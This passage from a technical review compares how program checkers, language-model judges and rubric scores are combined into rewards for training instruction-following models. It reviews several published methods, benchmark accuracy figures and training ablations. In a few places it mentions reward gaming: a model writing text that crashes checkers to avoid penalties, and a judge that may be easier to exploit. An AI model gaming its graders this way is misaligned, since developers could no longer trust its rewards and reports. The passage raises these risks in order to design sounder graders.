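| 148 words in a list with five bullet marks | pass | The code counts bullet marks as words |

AutoIF, an earlier method that Viswanathan and colleagues contrast with their own, generates test cases and uses a language model to filter out poor programs. Their method, RLCF, omits both steps and relies on instructing the model to write code only when the check is exact. Automatic test cases are better than none, but a model that misread the constraint when writing the checker may repeat the mistake in the test cases. Peng and colleagues inspected their programs by hand, which is practical for short scripts.

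The pass rate can also help identify faulty checkers. Guo and colleagues generate eight responses to each instruction and keep the instruction only if at least one response passes and no more than half do. They do this to select training prompts of suitable difficulty, but it also removes checkers that reject everything. After five rounds of adding constraints and testing again, they had 7,324 usable instructions and 10,772 that no response had passed. Their figures don't show how many of those 10,772 had faulty checkers and how many were contradictory or just difficult. A checker that accepts everything can still pass this filter if the other constraints keep the pass rate low enough.

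A checker that passes every test can still crash on an unusual response. Weng and colleagues' system then retries the checker and counts a fail if it still crashes. For a prompt with two checkers, one crash lowers a perfect code score from 1 to 0.5 and the reward by up to a quarter, although the response may have met the criterion. Leaving the crashed checker out of the average would avoid this penalty, but a model in training could then earn more reward by writing text that crashes checkers. Developers should probably keep counting crashes as fails and log each one so that someone can repair the checker.

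### The combination rules

VerIF reduces all the verdicts to two. H is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and S is the same for the soft constraints:

reward = (H + S) / 2

The reward can therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Peng and colleagues also mention multiplying H by S, which would leave only 0 and 1. To save time, the judge checks in a single pass whether the response meets all the soft constraints.

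RLCF scores each criterion separately. The judge gives every criterion a score from 0 to 100, including those that also have a program. Viswanathan and colleagues average 25 samples of this score to reduce random variation. If a criterion has a program, the program's result counts as 0 or 100 and is averaged with the judge's score. The total is the average of the criterion scores, weighted by importance.

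RLCF uses the total to choose between responses rather than directly as a reward. The model to be trained writes two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher total becomes the preferred example. Viswanathan and colleagues keep only the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any single criterion. If one response passes a program check and the other fails it, the gap on that criterion is 50 points even when the judge gives both the same score. Program checks therefore influence which pairs the model learns from as well as which response it should prefer.

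Weng and colleagues combine three scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = (rubric + code + a × global) / (2 + a)

The rubric score is a weighted average of the judge's verdicts, which can be yes (1), part (0.5) or no (0). The code score is the unweighted share of checkers that the response passes. The global score is the judge's overall rating from 0 to 10, divided by 10. If a prompt has no checkers, the formula becomes (rubric + a × global) / (1 + a).

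The number a determines how much the overall rating counts. Weng and colleagues set it to 1 when they rank finished responses. In training, they lower it linearly from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. They argue that responses differ widely in overall quality at first but later become more alike, and that specific requirements then distinguish them better. They didn't compare this schedule with alternatives.

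The methods also differ in how much computation they need. On a fever rubric with five checkable criteria and three judgement criteria, VerIF needs one judge call per response, Weng and colleagues' rule needs four, and RLCF needs 200 sampled scores. Grading the RLCF training data on eight H100 processors took 92 hours with 25 samples per criterion and 40 hours with five samples.

### The running example under each rule

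Suppose programs check criteria 1 to 5 of the fever rubric and a judge decides criteria 6 to 8. A response fails only criterion 4, because its source doesn't exist, and criterion 8, because its reasoning is inadequate. It loses 1 point for criterion 4 and 4 points for criterion 8, so its weighted average is 15/20 = 0.75.

Under VerIF's rule, the missing source makes H = 0 and the poor reasoning makes S = 0, so the reward is 0. This result depends heavily on how the criteria are labelled. Under VerIF's own list, the source criterion would go to the judge, so H would be 1 and the same response would get 0.5.

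Under Weng and colleagues' rule, the response passes four of five checks, for a code score of 0.8, and earns 10 of the 14 judged points, for a rubric score of 0.714. With a global score of 0.7 and a = 1, the reward is (0.714 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.74. (Their own rubrics use weights of 1 to 3, unlike the weights of 4 and 6 in this example.) If the judge rated the reasoning "part" instead of "no", the rubric score would rise to 12/14 and the reward to 0.79.

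For RLCF, the example needs a judge score for every criterion. The ones below are assumptions:

| Criterion | Weight | Program | Judge | Criterion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Word limit | 1 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 2. Bulleted list | 1 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 3. Dose | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4. Existing source | 1 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 5. Stiff neck | 1 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 6. Clinically appropriate | 6 | none | 80 | 80 |
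| 7. Clear to a parent | 4 | none | 90 | 90 |
| 8. Adequate reasoning | 4 | none | 30 | 30 |

Multiplying each criterion score by its weight and adding the products gives 1,470. Dividing by 20 gives 73.5 out of 100, close to the weighted average. The two scores would be identical if the judge always gave 0 or 100 and never made a mistake.

Because the citation in criterion 4 looked plausible to the judge, averaging gives the response 30 points for it even though the program found that the source doesn't exist. Averaging also hides disagreement between the program and the judge. A criterion with a program result of 0 and a judge score of 100 gets 50 points, the same as one that a judge alone considers half met. Storing both numbers would be more informative, and a person could then review the largest conflicts, since in each one the program or the judge is wrong.

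To show how the rules change a ranking, the next table adds the two fever responses from the first weighted-score example. The muddled one passes all five checks but gives bad advice. The long one exceeds the word limit, has no list and cites nothing, but is otherwise good. The assumed global scores, from top to bottom, are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Response | Weighted average | VerIF's rule | Three scores, a = 1 | Three scores, a = 0 |
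|---|---|---|---|---|
| False source, poor reasoning | 0.75 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Muddled | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Long but sound | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

VerIF's rule ranks the muddled response equal to the sound one and above the response that lacks only a real source and good reasons. In training, a model would learn to prefer the muddled response, which could delay a child's treatment, to the one with a false source. When *a* falls from 1 to 0, the sound response drops from first to second even though the verdicts stay the same, because its three failed checks count for more.

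### Hidden weights

A combination rule can override the weights that a rubric's author chose. On the fever rubric, the maximum score divides as follows:

| Rule | Programs | Judge on criteria | Judge's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 30% | 70% | none |
| VerIF's rule | 50% | 50% | none |
| RLCF | 15% | 85% | none |
| Three scores, a = 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three scores, a = 0 | 50% | 50% | none |

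VerIF's equal split favours hard constraints, which determine half the score but make up only about a fifth of the constraints in VerInstruct. However, a response that breaks a single constraint loses 0.5 whether that constraint is hard or soft. Once a response has broken one soft constraint, breaking more of them doesn't lower the score further.

The imbalance appears during training. Suppose a prompt has one hard constraint and five soft ones, and a model meets each of them 80% of the time, independently. It meets all five soft constraints in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its responses. If it learns always to meet the hard constraint, its average reward rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10. If it instead learns always to meet one particular soft constraint, its average reward rises by 0.5 × (0.8⁴ − 0.8⁵) = 0.04. Early in training, learning the hard constraint therefore raises the reward about two and a half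 times as much. This advantage shrinks as the model gets better at the other soft constraints.

Under the rule of Weng and colleagues, a checker's weight depends on how many checkers the prompt has. With a = 1, a single checker determines a third of the reward, while each of five checkers determines a fifteenth. In the fever rubric, the dose criterion has twice the weight of the word limit, but the two would count equally under this rule if both were program checks.

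A check that every response passes also shrinks the reward differences produced by the other scores. Suppose two responses have the same global score but their rubric scores differ by 0.3. Without checkers, their rewards differ by 0.3/2 = 0.15. After the developer adds a check that both pass, they differ by 0.3/3 = 0.10. This would hardly matter in many training methods, because they divide the rewards by their spread within a group of responses to the same prompt. Weng and colleagues leave out that division to preserve the size of the differences, so an easy check makes the model learn less from everything else in the prompt.

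A developer might reasonably give programs extra weight, because their verdicts on simple constraints are usually more accurate than a judge's. But a grader's accuracy is separate from the importance of the criterion it checks. A developer who wants to adjust for accuracy should do so openly, criterion by criterion, and calculate each grader's resulting share of the score before training.

### When a failed check should veto the score

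In a weighted average, high scores on other criteria can make up for any failure. A veto prevents this by setting the score to zero if the response fails a particular criterion. IFDecorator's all-or-nothing rule applies a veto to every criterion and to the separate check of the user's intent.

Vetoes make sense when a failure makes the rest of the response worthless. If another program will read the output as JSON, for example, a missing bracket makes the whole output unusable. Vetoes also limit the damage from false passes, because a response must pass every grader. Viswanathan and colleagues cite a finding that false passes often harm reinforcement learning more than false fails do, although it comes from work on reward models that interpret images.

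The main argument against vetoes is that false fails accumulate. Suppose five independent checkers each reject 7% of the responses that meet their criterion, about the lowest average rate that Huang and colleagues measured for mathematics checkers. If each checker has a veto, about 30% of flawless responses (1 − 0.93⁵) get zero. In the fever rubric's weighted average, a false fail on the word limit would lower the score by 0.05.

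Vetoes also give the model less to learn from. Guo and colleagues use groups of five responses. If a model completes an instruction one time in eight, all five responses will fail in about half of the groups. Every response in those groups gets zero, even one that missed only one constraint, so training has no better response to reinforce. A developer who adopts the veto without Guo and colleagues' difficulty filter would therefore waste many prompts.

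A checkable criterion should therefore have a veto only if failing it makes the response useless or dangerous, the checker rarely rejects correct responses, and the model already meets the criterion fairly often. Few of the fever criteria qualify. A parent can still use the advice in a response that cites a false source. An overdose is serious enough for a veto, but the current dose check would also reject responses that give the NHS's dose of 180 mg. A separate check could veto only responses that give a single dose above 210 mg, but it would have to distinguish single doses from the daily maximum of 840 mg.

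The failures that most deserve a veto often need a judge to detect them. Physicians often disagree about criteria such as "is clinically appropriate", the obvious candidate for a veto in the fever rubric, and a disputed verdict is a poor basis for a zero. A narrower criterion, such as "does not advise more than four doses in 24 hours", would be safer. A developer can also cap the score of a response that fails the criterion at, say, 0.5. Unlike a veto, the cap lets training distinguish a nearly good response from a hopeless one.

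### Counting the same requirement twice

Weng and colleagues build the rubric and the checkers separately from the same prompt. They instruct GPT-5, which writes the rubric, not to punish an error more than once, but this instruction applies only within the rubric, and GPT-5 isn't shown the checkers. They also ask it for criteria on format and key constraints, so a user's 150-word limit can become both a rubric criterion and a checker. The judge may then consider the limit a third time in the overall rating.

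Suppose the rubric's weights add up to 20 and the word limit has a weight of 3. With a = 1, a response that breaks the limit loses 3/20 of the rubric score, which lowers the reward by 0.05. If the prompt has five checkers, failing the word-limit checker lowers the reward by another 0.067. The duplicate criterion in the rubric therefore raises the total penalty by three quarters, from 0.067 to about 0.117. If the prompt has only one checker, failing it lowers the reward by 0.33, and the duplicate adds comparatively little.

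Duplication also brings back the errors that the program was supposed to remove. If the judge miscounts the words in a 148-word response, the response loses the 0.05 even though the checker passed it. The instructions reduce this risk somewhat by recommending low weights for criteria that nearly every response meets, but they also recommend the highest weight for key constraints, which could include an explicit word limit.

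RLCF also grades some criteria twice, but it averages the two results within the criterion, so the criterion keeps its original weight. Its overlap is between the judge's prompt, which is used for every criterion, and the extra criterion that Viswanathan and colleagues add to every checklist. Both cover whether the response avoids off-topic information and suits the context. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore qualities that the criterion doesn't concern. If the judge doesn't fully follow that instruction, a rambling response loses points on every line of the checklist and again on the extra one.

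The simplest way to prevent double counting is to write one list of criteria and send each criterion to exactly one grader, as VerIF does. A developer who builds the checkers and the rubric separately can give the extracted constraints to the rubric's author and ask them to leave those constraints out. The checkers then need to pass validation before anyone finalizes the rubric, because if a checker fails after its constraint has been left out, nothing grades that constraint.

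## Tests of graders against known answers

Researchers can compare the grading accuracy of programs and judges without training a model. They give several graders the same finished responses and check the verdicts against answers they already have. These answers come from a program in some studies and from people or other language models in others, and the source affects what the results mean.

### Pairs that differ in one kind of constraint

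Before building VerIF, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot on the IFBench for reward models. Each item has an instruction and two responses, and the grader picks the response that follows the instruction better. The worse response breaks only hard constraints (length, format or keywords) in some pairs and only soft ones (style or content) in others.

The pilot compared three graders. The first used programs to check every constraint, including the soft ones, the second used a judge for every constraint, and the third was a hybrid that divided the constraints between programs and a judge. The table gives the share of pairs in which each grader picked the better response.

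| Grader | Hard constraint broken | Soft constraint broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only (Qwen2.5-72B) | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

On each kind of pair, the hybrid did about as well as the better of its two parts. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, beat the larger Qwen model, but did particularly badly on keyword and length constraints. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because language models count poorly.

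Many of these figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because ties, where the grader gives both responses the same verdict, count as errors. If ties earned half a point instead, the programs' 13.2% on soft pairs would mean that they preferred the worse response at least 73.6% of the time, which is hard to believe of programs that mostly can't detect the difference.

QwQ-32B's accuracy on hard pairs was 31.5%, and the other 68.5% may therefore include ties as well as pairs where it preferred the worse response. The difference matters in training because a reversed preference rewards the model for the worse response, while a tie doesn't favour either one. Separate figures for correct choices, ties and reversals would have been more useful than a single accuracy figure.

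The generated programs picked the better response in only 60.6% of the hard pairs. Perfect checkers would do so nearly every time, because the worse response in these pairs breaks a constraint that a program should be able to check. Some of the programs were probably wrong or too lenient, and some format constraints are difficult to check in code. The pilot supports dividing the work between programs and a judge, but it also shows that automatically written programs can miss many violations.

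### Judges against IFEval's programs

Dash and colleagues tested judges on the criteria that programs handle best. They took responses from Command R7B, a small model, and asked two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, whether each response met each of its IFEval constraints. The judges were given one constraint at a time and had to answer yes or no. IFEval's programs supplied the correct answers.

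The tests measure each judge's sensitivity, the share of satisfied criteria it accepts, and its specificity, the share of violated criteria it rejects.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Violated criteria accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.0% | 71.2% | 28.8% |

Both judges accepted more than a quarter of the violations that a program had caught. If the same rate applied to the fever rubric, a 180-word response would have a 28% chance of passing the 150-word limit. The larger judge was no better than the smaller one, so a developer can't assume that a bigger model from the same family will fix the problem.

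The reliability of an individual verdict also depends on how often responses meet the criteria. If they meet 800 of 1,000, GPT-OSS-20B would accept about 698 of those and 57 of the 200 violations, so 7.5% of its acceptances would be wrong. It would reject about 102 satisfied criteria and 143 violated ones, so 42% of its rejections would be wrong. A developer who shows users the criteria they failed would often be reporting failures that didn't happen.

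The same rates can be used to estimate how often the judge ranks two responses correctly when they differ only in whether they meet one checkable criterion. If the judge's errors on the two are independent, it accepts the good response and rejects the bad one with probability 0.873 × 0.717, or 63%. It reverses these verdicts with probability 0.127 × 0.283, or 4%, and gives both responses the same verdict in the remaining 34% of cases. Ties are therefore far more common than reversals, which is consistent with the explanation of the low scores in the VerIF pilot.

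The judges may be somewhat better than these figures indicate, because IFEval's programs also make mistakes, such as failing a response when its required closing phrase is in bold. If one in ten of the recorded violations were false fails, they would explain at most 10 of the 28 percentage points.

Dash and colleagues also asked each judge for a single verdict on whether the response followed the whole instruction. Sensitivity fell to 47.7% for the smaller judge and 55.2% for the larger one, while specificity was 66.2% and 70.9%. These results are weaker evidence for grading each criterion separately than they appear, because the single verdict can depend on requirements that the programs don't check. In one example from the paper, a prompt asks for two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase. A response that lists *1984* can pass both program checks, yet a judge might reject it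 because the novel is usually classed as political fiction. The comparison counts that rejection as the judge's error, even though neither program checks the genre.

A better argument for separate verdicts is that averaging them reduces noise. Dash and colleagues prove that if a judge's errors on different criteria are independent, the variance of an equally weighted score over K criteria is at most 1/(4K). A reliable program removes the noise from the criteria it checks. Suppose a response meets all eight criteria of a rubric, and a judge accepts each satisfied criterion with probability 0.873. The standard deviation of the score is 0.118, and it falls to 0.093 if error-free programs check three of the criteria. This example assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the other five, which a test on IFEval constraints can't establish. Averaging also helps less if the judge's errors tend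 to occur together.

### What programs add to a judge's ranking

The pilot and the IFEval test compared programs with judges. Weng and colleagues instead measured how much programs improve a grader that already has a judge. They used RewardBench 2, which tests whether a grader ranks good responses above worse ones in six categories. One category, PreciseIF, covers instructions with precise requirements. They kept the judge fixed and varied which scores went into the reward, testing it with and without the code score. "Global" is the judge's overall rating of the response.

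| Judge | Judge's scores | PreciseIF, without and with code | Overall, without and with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Global | 34.4 → 46.6 | 66.3 → 68.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rubric | 41.7 → 51.8 | 72.2 → 73.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rubric and global | 44.2 → 53.8 | 76.5 → 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Global | 61.8 → 66.4 | 80.0 → 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Rubric | 54.4 → 59.6 | 77.0 → 77.8 |
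| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Rubric and global | 68.3 → 71.0 | 84.7 → 85.1 |

Programs raised the PreciseIF score in every row. The overall gains are small mainly because the overall score is the average of six categories, so a gain of 2.7 points in one category adds only 0.45. The same programs would have raised the overall score more on a benchmark with more checkable requirements.

Programs helped the weaker judge more. When the reward included both of the judge's scores, programs added 9.6 points to PreciseIF with the weaker judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 2.7 with the stronger one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one added 24.1 points without any programs. A developer who can make only one improvement should probably start with the judge, although programs are much cheaper to run once someone has written them.

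The programs may have slightly lowered scores for factuality, another of the six categories. Those scores fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points in all six comparisons. Perhaps some checkers enforced constraints that the prompt didn't contain, or gave weight to a trivial requirement when the responses differed in accuracy. But all six comparisons used the same prompts and checkers, so together they are weak evidence, not much stronger than a single comparison would be.

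Weng and colleagues' second test produced much larger effects. They took 100 prompts from VerInstruct, generated 16 responses to each and graded the same responses ten times, with and without the code score. Adding it had three effects:

| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked response passes every checker | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| Response that passes fewer checkers ranks higher | 14.8% | 3.1% |
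| Response moves between above and below average on regrading | 18.6% | 11.8% |

The results in the first two rows are partly circular because the checkers both contribute to the reward and define the correct ranking. Even a faulty checker would improve these figures if it had enough weight. For example, a word-limit checker with a reversed comparison would push long responses up the ranking, and the figures would still improve.

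The figures without code are more informative, provided the checkers are mostly right. They show that a judge with a rubric often ranked a response that met fewer of the user's explicit requirements above one that met more. But Weng and colleagues selected only prompts whose responses got different results from the checkers. On ordinary prompts, where all the responses often pass or fail together, the checkers would change the ranking less.

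Even with code, the top-ranked response failed at least one checker in 30.5% of cases. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, since a prompt could be included in the test even if none of its 16 responses passed every checker. In other cases, a response with better content may have ranked above one that passed every checker, and that ranking could well be right.

### Judges against human labels

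Human labels avoid this circularity and can cover criteria that no program can check. In RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues compared the verdicts of 18 judges with 2,458 human verdicts on research reports and the work of coding agents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which keeps a judge from scoring well by always giving the more common verdict. In the coding data, 83% of the criteria are satisfied, so a judge that accepted everything would score 83% on plain accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy.

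The table shows some of the results for research reports, by type of criterion.

| Judge | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.2 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.9 | 89.2 | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.9 | 85.9 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
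| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 52.2 |

All the judges scored at least 91.7 on format except Llama 3.1 8B, which did no better than chance. Most of the others did better on format than on anything else. Many of RuVerBench's format criteria also depend on content, and a judge can often check a date or time window by reading, without counting anything. This may be why the results seem to contradict the earlier tests, where judges were weakest on the criteria best suited to checking by program.

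Gemini averaged 94.7 over the four types, about the same as the two groups of human annotators, who averaged 94.5. The human average is biased upward, because wherever the two groups agreed, their verdict became the correct answer. If both groups made the same mistake, they would be marked right and a judge that avoided it would be marked wrong.

Judges did worse on coding agents, whose logs averaged 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 7,100 for the research reports. The best judge, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4. Several judges scored low on criteria about tool use, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1 and GPT-OSS-20B at 59.2. Programs might help, since some of these criteria concern only the order of calls in the log. The scores for this category are imprecise, though, because it contains about 92 criteria. If 17% of them are violated, as in the coding criteria overall,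 specificity depends on about 16 cases, and a mistake on one of those would change the balanced accuracy by about three points.

Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error. Some judges accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. The errors of the leading judges, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. Most errors therefore don't come from criteria that are impossible to judge, and a developer might catch many of them by comparing the verdicts of two different judges and sending the disagreements to a person.

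Judges' accuracy can also depend on the number of criteria per request. On a fifth of the coding data, all six judges that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate when they had to decide four or five criteria in one request, often by 10 points or more. On research reports the changes were small and mixed. A hybrid grader might therefore also be more accurate on the judgement criteria, because programs would check the word limit and similar criteria, leaving the judge fewer to decide. None of the benchmarks discussed here tested this directly.

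### Labels from other models

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, built a larger test of 3,486 cases by having language models supply most of the known answers. Four models first graded each response against its whole checklist, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then graded the remaining criteria one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the easy set of 2,034 cases. Two other models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments about the rest and gave their own verdicts. The cases on which these two agreed became the hard set of 1,452, and Pan and colleagues dropped the others.

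Language models have therefore disagreed at least once on every case in the test, so the scores understate how accurate judges are on ordinary criteria. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4 on the easy set and 56.0 on the hard set, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 89.6 to 75.9. On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7.

o3 has the highest score on the hard set, 84.8, but it has an advantage because it is one of the two models that decided the labels. Label errors also make close comparisons among the other judges unreliable. Two people labelled 160 cases from both sets and agreed with the models' labels on 85% of them. If 15% of the labels are wrong and the judge's errors are unrelated to the label errors, a judge that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right only 78% of the time (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15). The test can distinguish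 a good judge from a poor one, but a difference of two points is weak evidence that one judge is better.

Most judges had their lowest macro-F1 on compositional instructions, which combine several linked requirements. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 80.0 on hard cases with ordinary constraints but only 61.8 on compositional ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that compositional instructions are harder because the judge has to work out which part of the response each criterion refers to. ComplexBench's 2024 hybrid grader avoids part of this difficulty by having a model find the relevant passage first.

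### Whether newer judges can count

Judges have improved since the VerIF pilot, but these tests don't show that judges can replace programs for checking counts and exact format. Three of the tests include GPT-OSS-120B, and its balanced accuracy depends heavily on the kind of criterion and on who supplied the answers.

| Test of GPT-OSS-120B | Source of the known answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
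| IFEval constraints | Programs | 78.6 |
| RuVerBench, format | People | 93.9 |
| RuVerBench, numbers | People | 89.2 |
| RubricEval, easy | Language models | 89.6 |
| RubricEval, hard | Language models | 75.9 |

The 15-point gap between IFEval constraints and RuVerBench's format criteria probably has several causes. A response can break an IFEval word limit or ban on commas by a single word or comma, which is harder to spot than a missing table in a report. The human labels could also hide some of a model's errors, because annotators might miscount in the same way as the model, whereas a program would not.

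Weng and colleagues' comparison gives better evidence of progress, because the stronger judge gained less from the programs. It still gained 2.7 points on PreciseIF, so it had missed some of what the programs caught. The RuVerBench team tested stronger judges in April and May 2026, and the best scored above 95 on format. But none of these tests compares a leading 2026 judge with exact programs on word counts and letter counts.

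For simple counts, the comparison may matter less than it seems. Even if a judge checked a 150-word limit as accurately as a program, the program would be cheaper and give the same verdict every time. Better judges matter more for criteria that a program checks poorly, such as the search for "stiff neck", where a developer may do better to drop the program.

### Stability and accuracy

A judge is stable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same response again, and accurate if the verdict is correct. Developers can measure stability without human labels, but it can't substitute for accuracy. For example, a checker with a reversed comparison gives the same verdict every time it grades a response, and that verdict is almost always wrong.

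For yes-or-no verdicts, stability sets only wide limits on accuracy. Hisada and colleagues' judge changed its verdict on regrading in 7.3% of cases, and in each of those cases exactly one of the two verdicts must be right. The judge's average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 4%, if all its unchanged verdicts were wrong, to about 96%, if they were all correct (92.7% plus half of 7.3%).

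The RuVerBench results show that a more stable judge can be less accurate. Of the six judges that Peng and colleagues ran repeatedly, Seed 2.0 Pro was the most stable on coding agents, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points in its overall score. Kimi K2.6 had a standard deviation of 0.76 points, but its balanced accuracy was 84.3, compared with 78.7 for Seed. These deviations understate how often individual verdicts change, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

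Taking a majority vote over several runs makes a judge more stable, and more accurate if its errors are random. Peng and colleagues found that most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes most of the time. For example, a majority of five independent votes lowers a 30% chance of wrongly accepting a particular response to 16%, but raises a 70% chance to 84%.

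Tkachenko and colleagues measure both properties in Rubricon. Their judge receives only the response and one criterion, and they run it repeatedly to account for variation in its verdicts. They also compare its verdicts with those of experts who graded the same responses against the same rubrics, and report high agreement. Only this comparison is evidence that the judge is accurate.

The distinction also applies to the third measure in Weng and colleagues' regrading test. After they added the code score, fewer responses moved between above and below average, because part of the reward no longer changed from run to run. That is useful in training, which makes above-average responses more likely. But any fixed score that differs between responses could have the same effect, even an irrelevant one such as the number of commas.

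Testing a grader's accuracy requires a set of responses with known verdicts, including enough that violate the criterion. To measure a specificity of about 72% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 310 independent violations. For a word limit, a script can easily produce these by lengthening good responses until they exceed the limit. For "is clinically appropriate", physicians have to supply every verdict.

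## Training experiments that add or remove one kind of grader

A more accurate grader doesn't necessarily train a better model. Training depends on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, and random errors in those scores partly cancel out over thousands of prompts. Researchers can measure a grader's effect on the trained model directly with an ablation, in which they train the same starting model several times, remove or replace one part of the grader each time, and compare the resulting models.

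Peng and colleagues and Weng and colleagues each trained models with and without program checks. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also compares models trained with and without them. Dash and colleagues trained with judges and used programs as a reference, so they could compare the harm from bad criteria with the harm from bad verdicts. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used programs to check hard constraints and a trained classifier to check soft ones, then removed the programs.

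| Experiment | Starting model | Training prompts | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (VerIF) | Tulu 3 SFT, 8 billion parameters | About 22,000 from VerInstruct | Programs, judge or both |
| Weng and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | About 13,000 on instructions, writing and decisions | Scores included in the reward |
| Ren and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | About 13,600 with one to five constraints, plus mathematics and science | Programs or no programs |
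| Viswanathan and colleagues (RLCF) | Qwen2.5-7B, with and without instruction tuning | 130,000 chatbot requests | Programs, judge or both |
| Dash and colleagues | Command R7B | 56,339 with IFEval's types of constraint | Source of the criteria, and the judge |

### VerIF without its programs or its judge

Peng and colleagues trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each prompt (here 16) and favours those that score above the group's average. They tested the trained models on IFEval under the strict rule, on the third turn of Multi-IF, and on CFBench. Multi-IF extends IFEval-style instructions to longer conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraint types.

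| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Judge on every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Judge on soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Programs on hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

The most informative comparison is between the hybrid and the run that used the judge for every constraint, because both graded the same constraints. Adding programs to the judge raised scores by 2.8 points on both IFEval and Multi-IF, and by 2 points on CFBench. On IFEval, the judge alone gained 13.3 points, compared with 16.1 for the hybrid.

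The other two runs left some constraints without a grader. The model trained with programs alone did badly. Peng and colleagues suggest, probably correctly, that this was because most of the constraints in the training data were soft. On CFBench, it finished four points below its starting score. A reward that covers only length, format and keywords can't penalize a model for getting worse at everything else.

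Training with only the judge on soft constraints raised the IFEval score by 7.8 points, while training with only the programs raised it by 6.3, even though IFEval contains only checkable instructions. This is probably because VerInstruct counts as soft some constraints that IFEval also tests, such as paragraph counts. The soft-only run scored one point higher than the hybrid on CFBench, too small a difference to suggest that the programs did harm.

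The choice of judge mattered more than the programs. When Peng and colleagues kept the programs but replaced the QwQ-32B judge with Qwen2.5-72B, the IFEval score fell by 7.6 points to 76.9. They attribute the drop to VerIF's use of a single judge call to check all the soft constraints, which requires the kind of long reasoning that QwQ does. They then trained a 7B judge on about 130,000 of QwQ's assessments. The IFEval score was 80.0 with that judge, compared with 77.1 when the same 7B model judged without the extra training.

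During training, the reward rose faster with the judge alone than with programs alone. Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge may be easier to satisfy or exploit. That may be true, but the heights of the two reward curves aren't comparable, because they come from different graders applied to different constraints, and a lenient judge gives high rewards even if the model learns nothing.

### Programs added to a rubric and an overall rating

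Weng and colleagues kept the prompts, training settings and judge (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) fixed and changed only the reward. For comparison, they trained with Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model. The IFBench in the table is Pyatkin and colleagues' test of unseen constraints. On WritingBench, GPT-4.1 grades pieces of writing.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
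| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

Adding programs as graders raised scores by 3.5 points on IFEval and 2.0 on IFBench. The Skywork run improved the writing about as much as the rubric did but slightly lowered the IFEval score, which shows why explicit criteria help.

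The gain of 0.9 on WritingBench is more interesting, because programs can't check most of what makes writing good, but it is also less certain. The scores with and without programs have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4 over three runs, so the difference is about 2.4 standard errors. With so few runs, that is suggestive but not conclusive. The three runs also appear to be repeated tests of one trained model, so they wouldn't show how much the result would change if the team trained the model again.

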